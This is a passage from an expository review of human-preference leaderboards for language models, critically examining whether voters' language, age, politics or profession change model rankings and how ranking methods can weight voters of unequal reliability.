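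In the pooled data, opposite votes on the same two models cancelled out 72% of the votes with a winner. The pooled ranking gave the actual winner a chance of 70% or more in only about a tenth of votes. The language rankings looked far more decisive, with gaps between the best and worst models up to a hundred times as large, while the task rankings looked much like the pooled one. The five leading models moved 5 to 14 places on average between language families. Moondra and colleagues conclude that the apparent noise in the pooled ranking comes from groups that agree internally but disagree with each other.

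The cancelled votes are weak evidence for this. If 64 of 100 voters choose model A and 36 choose model B, the 36 votes for B cancel 36 of the votes for A, so 72% of the votes cancel. That would happen even if every voter had the same 64% chance of choosing A.

Voters don't have to be divided for the predictions to be cautious, either. A 70% chance of winning corresponds to a lead of 147 points, but the top 15 models in the pooled ranking are within 108 points of one another, so none of them could have a predicted 70% chance of beating another. Moondra and colleagues acknowledge that Arena also deliberately pairs similar models more often.

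They also understate the gaps between the models. They put the top model's chance of beating the fiftieth at no more than 53%, because the two were 50 points apart on Arena's website in May 2026. But a 50-point gap on the Elo scale means a 57% chance. Their conversion table wrongly uses powers of e (about 2.718) instead of powers of 10. If the table were right, the best of the 52 models would beat the worst only 67% of the time, and no winner's predicted chance under the pooled ranking could have reached 70%. In the votes that Moondra and colleagues analysed, the first and fiftieth models are 268 points apart, which means the first has an 82% chance of winning.

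### Fifty votes for fifty-two models

The decisive language rankings are the most important part of the argument, but small samples could also produce them. When 52 models are scored from a group of 50 votes, each model appears in fewer than two votes on average. If a model won its only vote, raising its score always makes that vote more probable, so no finite score fits best and the software stops at some very large number.

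The size of the reported gaps suggests that this happened often. The pooled scores span 277 points. A span a hundred times as large, about 27,700 points, would imply odds of 10^69 to 1 that the top model beats the bottom one, which no group of voters could justify.

Moondra and colleagues then judged each ranking on the same votes that had produced it. A separate fit will nearly always look better than the pooled ranking on this test, because it can fit chance patterns in its own votes. Suppose 52 equally good models met in 50 battles and each voter chose by tossing a coin. The fitted ranking would give most winners of those battles a high chance of winning, but it would predict new votes correctly only half the time.

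The same problem can explain why language seemed to matter more than task. Small groups of votes give extreme scores, whether the votes are grouped by language or by task. Slightly more than half of the prompts were in English, so the other 115 languages averaged fewer than 500 votes each, and many had far fewer. Even math, a small task category, would have had more than 7,000.

Moondra and colleagues included random groups of votes as a control, and these produced much smaller gaps than the language groups. But they do not state how large the random groups were. A random group of 5,000 votes can't serve as a control for a language with 60. A fair control would match each language with a random group of the same number of votes.

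Chance could also move the leading models by 5 to 14 places. A language family with 1,000 votes has about 38 votes per model, which gives an interval of roughly ±105 points and a typical error of about half that. In the pooled ranking, xAI's Grok-4 is third with 1,093 points and the fourteenth-place model has 1,039, so a typical error is enough to move Grok-4 down eleven places.

Grok-4 ranked last of 52 models in Afro-Asiatic languages, such as Arabic and Hausa. However, xAI released it on July 9, 2025, and the data end on July 25, so it may have received few votes in those languages.

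Some models in a group may have no votes linking them, even indirectly. Among the Italian votes on creative writing, an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick beat GPT-4.1 mini, and o3 beat an experimental Nova model from Amazon. Nobody compared either model in the first pair with either in the second, but the fit still ranked Llama first, o3 second, Nova third and GPT-4.1 mini last. Moondra and colleagues give this example as a limitation of their work.

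They also found five group rankings that together "cover" 96% of all votes, meaning that at least one of the five gave the winner a chance of 65% or more. The pooled ranking covered 21%. In one version, the five came from Thai prompts, Dutch creativity, Japanese math, Arabic code and Romanian domain knowledge. Extreme scores seem a likelier explanation for the high coverage than voters' tastes, since voters mostly write in English. A ranking with extreme scores makes a confident prediction about almost every vote. If five such rankings were each right only half the time, independently, at least one would be right on 97% of votes (1 − 1/2^5).

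A better test would fit each language's scores on 80% of its votes and use them to predict the other 20%. If the language scores predicted these unseen votes better than the pooled scores did, the differences would be real. For the smallest languages, the language scores would almost certainly do worse, because confident wrong predictions are penalized heavily. It would be fairer to start each language from the pooled scores and move them only as far as its votes justify. The English votes would be especially informative, since there are enough of them for a stable ranking. If language creates agreement, they should be clearly easier to predict than the votes of the whole crowd.

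The language labels also need checking. The 116 languages include Klingon, Volapük and Latin, so the detection software has probably mislabeled some short prompts or pieces of code.

### Four languages with thousands of votes

Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, used larger groups from the same release. They kept 23 models and the four most common languages, which left 26,172 votes in English, 4,842 in Polish, 3,530 in Russian and 2,565 in Chinese. For each pair of models, they checked whether the majority preferred the same model in every language. These are the five pairs with the most disagreement, with the number of votes in each language.

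| Preferred in English | Preferred in most other languages | English | Polish | Russian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 54 | 17 | 10 | 5 |
| Gemma 3 | Llama 4 Maverick | 64 | 13 | 13 | 8 |
| Mistral Medium | Llama 4 Maverick | 127 | 30 | 14 | 19 |
| o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 115 | 28 | 11 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Qwen3 30B | 64 | 20 | 8 | 10 |

Russian voters sided with the English ones on the last pair. Otherwise, English stood alone each time.

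The four groups are large, but each cast few votes on any one pair. If Chinese speakers chose Opus 4 over Gemini 2.0 Flash 60% of the time, a sample of five votes would still favor Flash about 32% of the time. Khalaf and colleagues also picked these examples from 253 pairs because they were the most extreme, and they report no significance test. When two models are equally good, the English result will differ from the result in all three other languages one time in eight by chance, so 40 evenly matched pairs would produce about five such reversals.

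Khalaf and colleagues report "reversal rates" of 42% to 47% for these pairs, which makes the disagreement sound greater than it is. The rate is the chance that two different languages, drawn according to their numbers of votes, have majorities on opposite sides. If the languages on one side have a share s of the pair's votes, the rate is 2s(1 − s), so it cannot exceed 50%. It also ignores the size of each majority, so English voters who split 51 to 49 and Polish voters who split 49 to 51 count as a complete reversal.

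The same votes could support a stronger test. If the votes were spread over 23 models, each model's score would have an interval of roughly ±32 points in Polish and ±14 in English. A difference of more than about 35 points between a model's lead over the average model in one language and its lead in the other would be detectable, although a few of the 23 models might show a difference that large by chance.

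Khalaf and colleagues did test one result on unseen votes. They looked for a mix of models that would protect the language that the usual choice served worst, and that language did better on the 20% of votes they had set aside. This is some evidence of real differences between languages. But a mix also depends less on one model's lucky results, so its results could carry over better to new votes even if voters in every language had the same preferences. The gap between the mix's results on old and new votes shrank from about 6% to 2%.

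### Fluency, tasks or taste

If Polish and English votes do rank the models differently, the cause could be the models rather than the voters. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) reports that an AI judge consistently gave lower scores to models' answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew than to their answers in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese. English answers translated into Hindi scored higher than Hindi answers translated into English, so the judge was not simply marking down Hindi text. However, a drop in quality changes the ranking only if some models drop more than others.

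Exams can measure that without relying on anyone's preferences. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) tested models on more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages, most of them from local school, university and professional exams. The rankings in individual languages mostly followed the overall one. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the best model overall. Another model beat it in 36 languages, but the difference was statistically significant in only 8. The rankings that agreed least with the overall one were in Oromo, Tangale, Maithili, Jju and Ewe, all languages in which AI developers have little training text.

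Models therefore differ in which languages they handle best, but an average of about 2,400 questions per language was often too few to identify a new winner with confidence. A group of 50 votes is much less likely to do so.

Rankings could also differ between languages because their speakers ask about different things. On questions with the same answer everywhere, such as those about physics, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 4.1 percentage points higher than Claude Opus 4.7. On questions about local knowledge found mainly in local sources, such as those about folk customs, its lead was 8.2 points. If speakers of one language asked more about local matters, they would favour Gemini more, even if both models wrote their language equally well.

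Arena's prompts probably differ in this way from one language to another. On compar:IA, the French government's arena, schools account for much of the use, and Termignon and colleagues warn that its ranking depends on the prompts and on who chooses to take part. A difference between French and English votes might therefore come from comparing homework prompts with programming prompts. Researchers could check by comparing languages within one kind of task, but each comparison would have far fewer votes. If a quarter of the Polish votes in Khalaf and colleagues' data were on coding, using only those votes would widen each model's interval to more than ±60 points.

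People who share a language may also have different needs. Romanou and colleagues found that asking about regional facts in Spanish instead of English helped more than average for Cuba, Bolivia and Costa Rica, and less than average for Panama and Uruguay. A ranking for Spanish prompts would average over these countries.

### Judging the language separately

An ordinary vote doesn't show whether the voter disliked what an answer said or how it was written. In *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025) built an arena for Basque that asked voters about each separately. Basque is a useful test because it is unrelated to Spanish or English, and a standard collection of web text contains about 1,000 times less Basque than English.

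The arena ran for 14 days and collected 12,890 judgments from about 1,680 people. Participants stated their education and Basque level before they began, and most had a degree and spoke Basque at a high or native level. They wrote their own prompts and chose the better answer, or a tie, separately for content and language. If the two choices conflicted, they also gave an overall verdict. Sainz and colleagues offered prizes for activity, which attracted some people who voted carelessly to win them. They banned those they caught.

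The table shows GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. Sainz and colleagues had trained two of the Llama versions further on Basque text. B stands for billions of parameters, a measure of a model's size.

| Model | Content | Language | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1183 | 1093 | 1188 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1150 | 1082 | 1153 |
| Llama 70B, trained on Basque | 1127 | 1083 | 1141 |
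| Llama 8B, trained on Basque | 1047 | 1038 | 1050 |
| Llama 8B, original | 766 | 783 | 722 |

Voters saw little difference in the quality of the top three models' Basque. GPT-4o leads the larger Llama by 10 points on language, within the margin of error, but by 56 points on content, which corresponds to 58% of the votes. Fluency therefore explains little of GPT-4o's lead. The original small Llama, however, trails its Basque-trained version by 255 points on language and 281 on content. Poor Basque probably hurt it on both questions, since an answer that is hard to read also seems less helpful.

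The arena's overall ranking closely matched the models' average scores on Basque tests (rank correlation above 0.8) but did not correlate with their scores on Spanish tests. But most of the models in the arena were experimental versions of Llama, and training on Basque had made some of them worse at Spanish and English. Commercial models, which developers train on many languages at once, may differ much less from one language to another.

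Claude scored higher than GPT-4o on every Basque test that Sainz and colleagues report for both, and voters rated the two models' Basque about equally, but GPT-4o finished 35 points ahead overall. Voters may have liked the way GPT-4o presented its answers, or they may have asked for things that the tests don't cover.

Even if taste was the cause, it may not be specific to Basque speakers, because no one else judged these answers. To find out, researchers could translate the same pairs of answers into Spanish and English, check that the translations are equally good, and ask speakers of each language to vote. Everyone would then judge the same prompts and content, so any disagreement beyond chance would have to come from the voters.

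## Do age, ethnicity, politics or profession change which model people prefer?

Arena's data don't identify voters by age, ethnicity, politics or profession, so the evidence comes from recruited panels. One of the largest belongs to HUMAINE, a project of Prolific, which pays people to take part in online studies. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Nora Petrova, Andrew Gordon and Enzo Blindow describe how 23,404 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom compared 28 models.

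Participants came from 22 groups: three age bands and four ethnic groups in both the US and the UK, plus supporters of three US political camps and five UK parties. They earned £9 an hour and chose their own topic. Each message went to two anonymous models at once, and participants had to send at least three messages before voting. They then picked the better model, or a tie, in five categories: task performance, communication style, how smoothly the conversation went, trust and safety, and overall preference.

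Prolific also sells custom evaluations and preference data to AI developers. *Prolific in 2025* (Sinha, 2025) presents HUMAINE as expertise the company now applies to its customers' projects. Prolific therefore benefits if developers believe that it matters who judges a model.

### One score plus adjustments

Fitting a separate ranking for each group would produce a lot of noise, so Petrova and colleagues fit one statistical model to all the votes. Each AI model has a global score θ, and each group a voter belongs to raises or lowers it by a small adjustment u. For a given voter, model A's strength is

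s(A) = θ(A) + [u_age(A) + u_ethnicity(A) + u_politics(A)] / √3

Dividing by √3 keeps the three adjustments together about as large as a single one. If η is A's strength minus B's, the chances are

P(A wins) = e^η / (e^η + e^(−η) + ν)

P(tie) = ν / (e^η + e^(−η) + ν)

P(B wins) = e^(−η) / (e^η + e^(−η) + ν)

Each of the five questions has its own value of ν, which sets how common ties are. Between two equal models, ν = 0.22 gives 10% ties and ν = 3.7 gives 65%.

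The fit also estimates a typical size, τ, for each kind of adjustment. If votes differ consistently by age, τ for age grows and allows large age adjustments; otherwise it stays small and pulls them all towards zero. Before any votes are included, the method starts from a typical adjustment of roughly 15 Arena points. This protects against extreme scores in tiny language groups, because a few lucky wins hardly move a model's score.

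The formula assumes that being over 55 has the same effect on a Democrat as on a Republican. Petrova and colleagues checked this only for ties. In the US, no combination of two traits changed the tie rate by more than 2 percentage points beyond the traits' separate effects. In the UK, the largest such change was 8.5 points, but some combinations included very few people. The sample had only 26 Black supporters of Reform UK, and a tie rate based on 26 votes has a typical error of about 6 points.

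### Reweighting to match a population

HUMAINE's groups are similar in size, but real populations are less evenly divided. Post-stratification corrects for this by weighting each group by its share of the population. If model A's share of the votes against model B falls with age, for example, the overall result depends on the voters' age mix. The table compares the age mix of voters on Showdown, Scale AI's arena, with that of US adults.

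| Age | A's share of votes (invented) | Share of Showdown's users | Share of US adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 60% | 58.2% | 29.3% |
| 35–54 | 52% | 34.4% | 32.7% |
| 55 and over | 40% | 7.4% | 38.0% |

A wins 55.8% of the votes and leads by 40 points among Showdown's users, but when the voters' ages match those of US adults, it wins 49.8% and the two models are level. HUMAINE applies the census weights to the adjustments instead of the win rates, adds the result to each model's global score, and calculates how many points the model would earn from one comparison with each of the other models.

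Reweighting can correct for a sample having too few older people, but not for those people being unusual for their age. *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes* compares how 1,510 Americans from Prolific and 1,099 from panels run by Ipsos and other firms answered the same survey. Even after weighting by the census, their answers differed significantly on 82% of the questions. Among the Prolific participants, 64% had talked with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the others. The survey asked about attitudes to AI, such as whether to ban sentient machines, rather than which chatbot people prefer. But experience with AI could affect those preferences too, since Arena's voters seem to have become harder to please as they got used to it.

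### What the groups preferred

Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. Petrova and colleagues measured how much a model's rank within a group differed from its overall rank. The average difference was 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups.

Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans under 35 but fifth among those over 55, and second among Britons under 35 but tenth among those over 55. A shift this large, when picked out from 28 models, is often partly luck, but the same pattern appeared among different people in two countries. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better among older people and ranked first with them in both countries.

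People over 55 also declared more ties on the overall winner than people under 35 (12.5% against 9.7%). With a few thousand votes in each age band, this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. On task performance, ties rose with age from 32% to 39%.

How often people voted for a tie depended far more on the question they were answering than on their age. Only 10% of votes on the overall winner were ties, compared with 65% on trust and safety. Most conversations were requests for information, with sport and cooking among the most common subjects, so many people probably saw nothing relevant to safety. The five answers also overlap heavily. According to Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, which covers votes up to June 2026, a single underlying factor explains 65% of the variation in them. People seem to decide which model they like and then answer the other questions to match.

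### How much of the shift is chance?

Each group supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, or about 160 per model. In a ranking fitted to one group alone, each model's score would have an interval of roughly ±52 Arena points. If the 28 scores were evenly spaced over 270 points, about the span of the 52 models in LMArena's 2025 release, neighbouring models would be 10 points apart. Chance would then move a model about two places on average, even if every group had identical tastes.

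Petrova and colleagues' method reduces this noise by pulling the adjustments towards zero. The smaller shifts for ethnicity and politics suggest how much noise remains. Those groups are about as large as the age groups, so if chance affected all three traits equally, it could account for at most about 1.3 of the 2.8 places for age. However, the method pulls less where it finds larger differences, so it leaves more noise in the age results. Age probably divides people more than the other two traits, but part of the 2.8 places could still be due to chance.

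The difference between 1.5 and 1.3 is too small to interpret. In the project's first release, described in *HUMAINE* (2025), ethnicity divided people more than politics did, but the later data reversed the order. A direct test would be to shuffle participants' ages at random, repeat the analysis and record how far the ranks move. Prolific has published the data, so anyone could run this test.

### One per cent of the variation, several places in the ranking

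By June 2026 HUMAINE covered 51 models, and Prolific had become sceptical about demographics. Age, country, education and ethnicity together explained only about 1% of the variation in how people judge. That figure mostly describes how people give feedback, such as how much they write in their comments and whether they prefer a model on every question or only on some. It doesn't measure how much favourite models differ between groups, so it isn't a retraction of the earlier findings.

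In the same update, Prolific reports that DeepSeek's models and Qwen's flagship ranked three to four places higher in the US than in the UK, while Claude Opus and OpenAI's chat models ranked three to four places higher in the UK. Prolific's explanation is that a preference too weak to predict one person's vote can still shift an average over thousands of people.

A group difference that explains little of the variance in votes can still change a model's rank by several places. Suppose half of all voters choose A over B 54% of the time and the other half choose it 46% of the time. Knowing which half a voter belongs to explains only 0.6% of the variance in the votes. But A is 28 rating points above B in one half and 28 points below it in the other. If neighbouring models are 10 points apart, this 56-point difference equals five or six places.

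### Showdown's segments

Like Prolific, Scale AI sells human feedback to AI developers. Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) reports that Showdown's voters are Scale's contributors, who get free access to leading models but no pay for voting. Scale verifies each contributor's country, age, education and profession, and limits each person to one account.

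This makes Showdown's voters better documented than Arena's, but not typical of the public. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), their median age is 31 and about 89% have been to college. Asia has 32% of users, North America 25% and Europe 20%. Heavy voters don't dominate the results, since people with fewer than 20 votes cast 95% of the total.

*Introducing SEAL Showdown* (Gu, 2025) reports that ChatGPT ranked first alone in Europe and tied with Claude for first on the other continents. In Africa and Oceania, Gemini also tied for first. ChatGPT ranked first alone among people aged 30 to 50, tied with Claude among younger users, and tied with both Claude and Gemini among those over 50.

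Most of these differences could appear even if everyone had the same tastes. Showdown lets models with overlapping confidence intervals share a rank, and small segments produce more ties because fewer votes make the intervals wider. In September 2025, GPT-5 Chat had 1,113 points, Claude Opus 4.1 had 1,094 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 1,060. The intervals of GPT-5 Chat and Opus were so close that removing about a quarter of the votes would have produced a tie. With the same scores, Gemini would join the tie in any segment with less than about 9% of the votes. It did join in Africa (8.6% of users) and Oceania (2.1%), but not in South America (11.6%).

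ChatGPT's sole leads in Europe and among people aged 30 to 50 are harder to explain this way, because segments of those sizes should have shown a tie. These leads may reflect real preferences or a few lucky wins. Gemini's tie among people over 50 is weak evidence by itself, but it agrees with HUMAINE, which had different participants and also found that older people ranked Gemini higher than younger people did.

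### Profession

*How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* (Gu, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether people in different professions prefer different models, using the Showdown votes that Scale had sorted by profession. It compares a regression that ignores profession with one that includes it. The test statistic was 393, or 305 after allowing for the topic of the prompt. If profession made no difference, it should be about 209, the number of extra coefficients, give or take 20.

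The result is statistically clear, but the effect is small. With more than 100,000 votes, we would expect a result like this if profession typically changed a model's chance of winning by about two percentage points, or one and a half after allowing for topic. The test treats every vote as independent, although many people voted several times. If repeat voting inflated the statistic by a quarter, the result after allowing for topic would no longer be significant.

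In 32,535 coding votes, software engineers liked all four Claude 4.5 entries more than other people did. The entries were two models, each with and without thinking, so the four results are not independent. Engineers also ask different questions. In a larger sample, they and other technical professionals wrote 30% of the technology questions but 50% of those about running large-scale infrastructure. Medical professionals asked about surgery and severe psychiatric disorders, while the public asked about sleep and exercise. All of these fall under the same broad label, health, so some of the apparent effect of profession may come from the prompts.

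HUMAINE has the same weakness, because its participants chose their own topics. If older people ask more about their health, a model that is good at health questions will rise in their ranking even if young people would judge those answers the same way.

### Different people, same answers

Giving everyone the same material removes this problem. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the US and Germany rate answers from a shared set of 1,761. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and people in their fifties rated them 41% less helpful than people under 31 did. Raters in the same group still disagreed a great deal. Agreement about toxicity within each group was between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where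 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

These gaps show that groups can react differently to the same text, but all the answers came from one model, so the gaps don't show whether the groups would rank models differently. If people in their fifties found every model less helpful by the same amount, their ranking would be the same as everyone else's.

Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, did compare groups' rankings. They held 192 debates about British politics among 13 students and nine systems built on three language models. Then 3,234 people in the UK, recruited through Prolific, saw pairs of excerpts and judged which debater was more persuasive. Seven people judged each pair, and their agreement was only 0.19 on the same kind of scale. Yet nearly every group's ranking was close to the overall one.

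The third column below shows how many of the 231 pairs of debaters a group ranked in a different order from the whole sample. The last column shows the number expected by chance if only the group's size mattered, scaled to match the average of all the groups.

| Group | Judgments | Pairs in a different order | Expected from group size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 5,580 | 6 | 7 |
| Men | 4,095 | 11 | 9 |
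| Left-leaning | 4,773 | 7 | 8 |
| Centre | 3,582 | 8 | 10 |
| Right-leaning | 1,341 | 25 | 19 |
| 18–30 | 2,322 | 10 | 14 |
| 31–40 | 2,943 | 13 | 12 |
| 41–50 | 2,037 | 18 | 15 |
| 51–60 | 1,425 | 19 | 19 |
| 61–70 | 795 | 24 | 26 |
| Over 70 | 174 | 51 | 57 |

Robinson and colleagues suggest that older people may apply different criteria, but they caution that they did not test whether the differences could be due to chance and that group size may explain some of them. From the table, group size appears to explain nearly all of them. People over 70 disagree most with the overall ranking and also supplied by far the fewest judgments. Only the right-leaning group is noticeably further from the overall ranking than expected for its size, and the difference is small.

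A ranking can be stable even when individual judges often disagree. If each judge picks the better debater 60% of the time, two judges agree only 52% of the time. But a majority of 42 judges, the number who compared each pair of debaters, would be right about nine times in ten. If every group has the same mix of opinions, each group's ranking will be a noisier version of the overall one.

### When group rankings should differ

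Groups should rank competitors differently when the competitors have similar scores but vary in something the groups value differently. In the persuasion study, all nine AI systems finished above all 13 students, and a modest difference in taste could not close that gap. HUMAINE, by contrast, compared leading chatbots with one another. If a group's preference shifts a model's score by 28 points, the model moves almost three places when neighbouring models are 10 points apart, but none when they are 50 apart. Adding models to a leaderboard narrows the gaps between them, so groups look more divided even if nobody's preferences change.

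Groups can also rank models differently because they write different prompts. HUMAINE's labels would allow a comparison of age groups on health questions alone, the largest subject at 13% of conversations. But that would leave about 1,000 votes in each age band, or some 74 per model, and an interval of ±76 points around each score. Showing young and old voters the same few hundred pairs of answers from Gemini and Magistral would be a more efficient way to find out whether older people like Gemini's answers or just ask the questions it answers well.

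## How can a ranking allow for voters of unequal reliability?

Voters also differ in how careful they are. One person checks a calculation before choosing an answer, while another clicks a button just to see the models' names. The ordinary Bradley-Terry fit gives their votes equal weight. Arena excludes voters whose choices look arbitrary, but this doesn't separate fairly careful voters from very careful ones. Several statistical models instead estimate each voter's reliability and weight the votes accordingly.

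### One extra number per voter

The simplest extension multiplies the score difference by the voter's own factor, γ:

P(the voter prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(a − b)))

Suppose that A is better than B by 0.5, or about 87 Arena points.

| Voter's factor | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|
| 2 | 73% |
| 1 | 62% |
| 0 | 50% |
| −1 | 38% |

If every voter has a factor of 1, this is the ordinary ranking model. A voter with a factor of 0 chooses at random, and one with a negative factor tends to choose the worse AI model.

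There is no answer key, so the software has to estimate the scores and the factors together. It usually starts by giving every voter the same factor and fitting the scores. It then raises the factors of voters who usually agree with those scores and lowers the factors of those who don't. It refits the scores with the new factors and repeats both steps until the scores and factors barely change.

The votes alone don't determine the scale or direction of the scores. Doubling every factor and halving every score gap gives the same predictions, so researchers have to fix the average factor by convention. Reversing the sign of every factor and every score also gives the same predictions but turns the ranking upside down. Choosing between the two rankings requires another assumption, usually that most voters are right.

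The benefit can be large if reliability varies a lot. When two models are evenly matched, one vote from someone with a factor of 2 carries as much information as four votes from people with a factor of 1. If half of the voters have a factor of 2 and the rest vote at random, knowing who is in each group helps as much as doubling the number of votes. If the two groups have factors of 1.5 and 0.5, it helps as much as adding 25% more votes. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) proved that estimating reliability gives more precise scores in large samples, provided that voters differ only in reliability.

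Weighting votes by reliability can make a ranking more precise, but it need not change the order. If no voter's reliability factor is negative, and careful and careless voters see the same mix of pairs, an ordinary fit reaches the same order once it has enough votes, because careless votes add noise without favouring the worse model. So if reliability weights reorder a ranking based on millions of votes, carelessness alone probably doesn't explain the change.

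### Reversed votes and coin tosses

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, wanted to rank items using paid online workers, some of whom answered at random. Their method, Crowd-BT, gives each worker a probability η of reporting the true order. If P is the ordinary Bradley-Terry chance that A beats B, then

P(the worker prefers A to B) = ηP + (1 − η)(1 − P)

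A perfect worker has η = 1, and one who answers at random has η = 0.5. A worker with η = 0 always reports the opposite of the true order, so Crowd-BT reverses the votes and uses them. This formula describes slips better than poor judgement, because a worker with η = 0.8 gets one in five comparisons wrong however obvious the answer is. A voter with a low positive γ makes fewer mistakes as the gap between the two models grows.

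Crowd-BT starts with every η at 1, then alternates between fitting the scores and fitting the workers' probabilities. It also adds an imaginary item that wins once and loses once against every real item, which fixes the zero point and prevents infinite scores. Chen, Bennett and colleagues tested it on 12,728 judgements by 624 workers about which of two texts was harder to read. Crowd-BT put 69.8% of the text pairs in the right order, compared with 68.2% for ordinary Bradley-Terry.

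Crowd-BT's starting values determine whether its ranking comes out in the right order or reversed. In simulations where workers reported the true order only a third of the time on average, it ordered just 11% of pairs correctly, so its ranking was almost completely reversed. Setting the starting values from each worker's answers on five pairs whose true order was known raised this to 90%.

*Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2019) derives the factor γ from a model of how people judge. Each person forms an impression of each item, equal to its true score plus random noise divided by γ, and chooses the item with the better impression. One kind of noise gives the formula with γ above. Bell-shaped noise gives a similar model named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. The fitting procedure alternates between small improvements to the scores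 and to the factors, and shifts the scores after each round so that they add up to zero. It needs a reasonable starting point because the scores and factors together can have more than one best fit. Jin and colleagues report that their method outperformed earlier ones at ranking texts by difficulty and countries by population.

*am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied the same formula to Arena. The software adjusts all the scores and factors together, then rescales the factors to add up to 1. This rule determines which end of the ranking is the top, because the positive factors must outweigh the negative ones. When Liu and colleagues left out the rule and ran the fit from five random starting points, two rankings appeared to have one end at the top and three the other.

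The researchers tested am-ELO on LMSYS's early release of 33,000 conversations, but kept only people with at least 50 votes, which left 42 people and 4,321 votes. They measured how often a method gives a randomly chosen win a higher predicted chance than a randomly chosen loss. This rose from 0.750 with ordinary scores to 0.758, a gain about as large as the margin of error on each figure. Stability improved more. When the researchers randomised or reversed some people's votes, am-ELO's ranking changed about 30% as much as the ordinary one, and nearly all of the altered voters received negative factors. But a simulated voter who reverses every choice is much easier to detect than a real person who is sometimes distracted.

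A newer method never reverses a vote. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, assume that a rater judges properly with probability q and otherwise tosses a coin:

P(the rater prefers A to B) = qP + (1 − q)/2

The fit first estimates the chance that each vote was a real judgement. Suppose a rater with q = 0.8 chooses a model that had a 64% chance of winning. The chance that the vote was a real judgement is 0.8 × 0.64 / (0.8 × 0.64 + 0.1), or 84%. If the chosen model had only a 10% chance of winning, the result is 44%. The fit then weights the votes by these percentages to update the scores, and averages each rater's percentages to update q. Starting assumptions about typical scores and raters keep the estimates from becoming extreme, and each round is guaranteed to fit at least as well as the last. Since q can't be negative, reversing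 the scores no longer gives an equally good fit.

Aczel and colleagues repeatedly drew new samples of raters and checked how often each method's top item matched that of a reference ranking. On Prolific's HUMAINE data, accounting for rater quality raised the match rate from 97.4% to 98.5%. In a study of image compression with raters of mixed quality, it raised the rate from 75.3% to 99.3%. The full ranking hardly improved in either case. Two of the researchers worked for Mabyduck, a company that sells this kind of evaluation and paid for the image study.

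### Too few votes per person

Arena would struggle to use any of these methods on most of its voters. If a typical pair of models is 100 points apart, estimating a person's factor to within ±1 takes about 50 votes, and even that margin is barely enough to tell an ordinary voter from someone tossing a coin. Voters in the 2023–24 log cast 3.7 votes on average, which gives a margin of almost ±4. Liu and colleagues' minimum of 50 votes was therefore sensible, but it excluded 87% of the votes.

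Aczel and colleagues also found that modelling rater quality helped little when each rater made only a few comparisons. It can even make the results worse. On HUMAINE, a version of Crowd-BT found the reference winner 82.7% of the time, much less often than the method that ignored rater quality.

AI judges don't have this problem, because researchers can ask them for thousands of verdicts. In *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) applied the formula with γ to language models that judge other models' answers. They proved that the votes determine all the scores and factors if every factor is positive, the factors' logarithms average zero, and the models are not all equally good. When ten AI judges assessed early Arena conversations, weighting the judges raised the correlation with the human ranking from 0.970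 to 0.996. It also moved GPT-4 from third place to first, but its lead was only 0.003, and the interval around its score was about ±0.2.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence*, added each judge's own leanings, r:

log-odds that the judge prefers A to B = γ(a − b) + r(A) − r(B)

To separate the leanings from the shared scores, the researchers require each model's leanings to cancel out across the judges and to be uncorrelated with the shared scores. The factors must average 1. The fit alternates between estimating the judges' numbers and the models' numbers, restoring these conditions after each round. The table shows how often each method predicted verdicts left out of the fit.

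| Data | Shared scores only | With reliability | With reliability and leanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Arena conversations | 58% | 58% | 65% |
| MT-Bench, a set of test conversations | 70% | 70% | 76% |
| UltraFeedback, a collection of rated answers | 61% | 62% | 70% |
| Xu and colleagues' own data | 61% | 61% | 62% |

Reliability alone made almost no difference, but the judges' leanings mattered a good deal on three of the four datasets. Human voters may vary more than AI judges in how careful they are, so reliability could matter more on Arena. Still, these results suggest that a judge who disagrees with the others is not necessarily a bad judge.

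### Eighty voters against twenty

Suppose 100 careful voters compare a list of models, each casting hundreds of votes. Eighty like warm, detailed answers and twenty like blunt, short ones, so the two groups' scores for the models are exactly opposite. For example, model A is 174 points (one unit) better than model B for the majority and 174 points worse for the minority.

A wins 73% of the majority's votes and 27% of the minority's, or 64% overall. This gives A a 99-point lead in direct matches, close to its average advantage of 104 points across all 100 people (0.8 × 174 − 0.2 × 174). The reliability models give a different result.

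| Method | What happens to the minority's votes | A's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | They count equally | 99 |
| Crowd-BT, or factors that can be negative | They count in reverse, as support for A | 174 |
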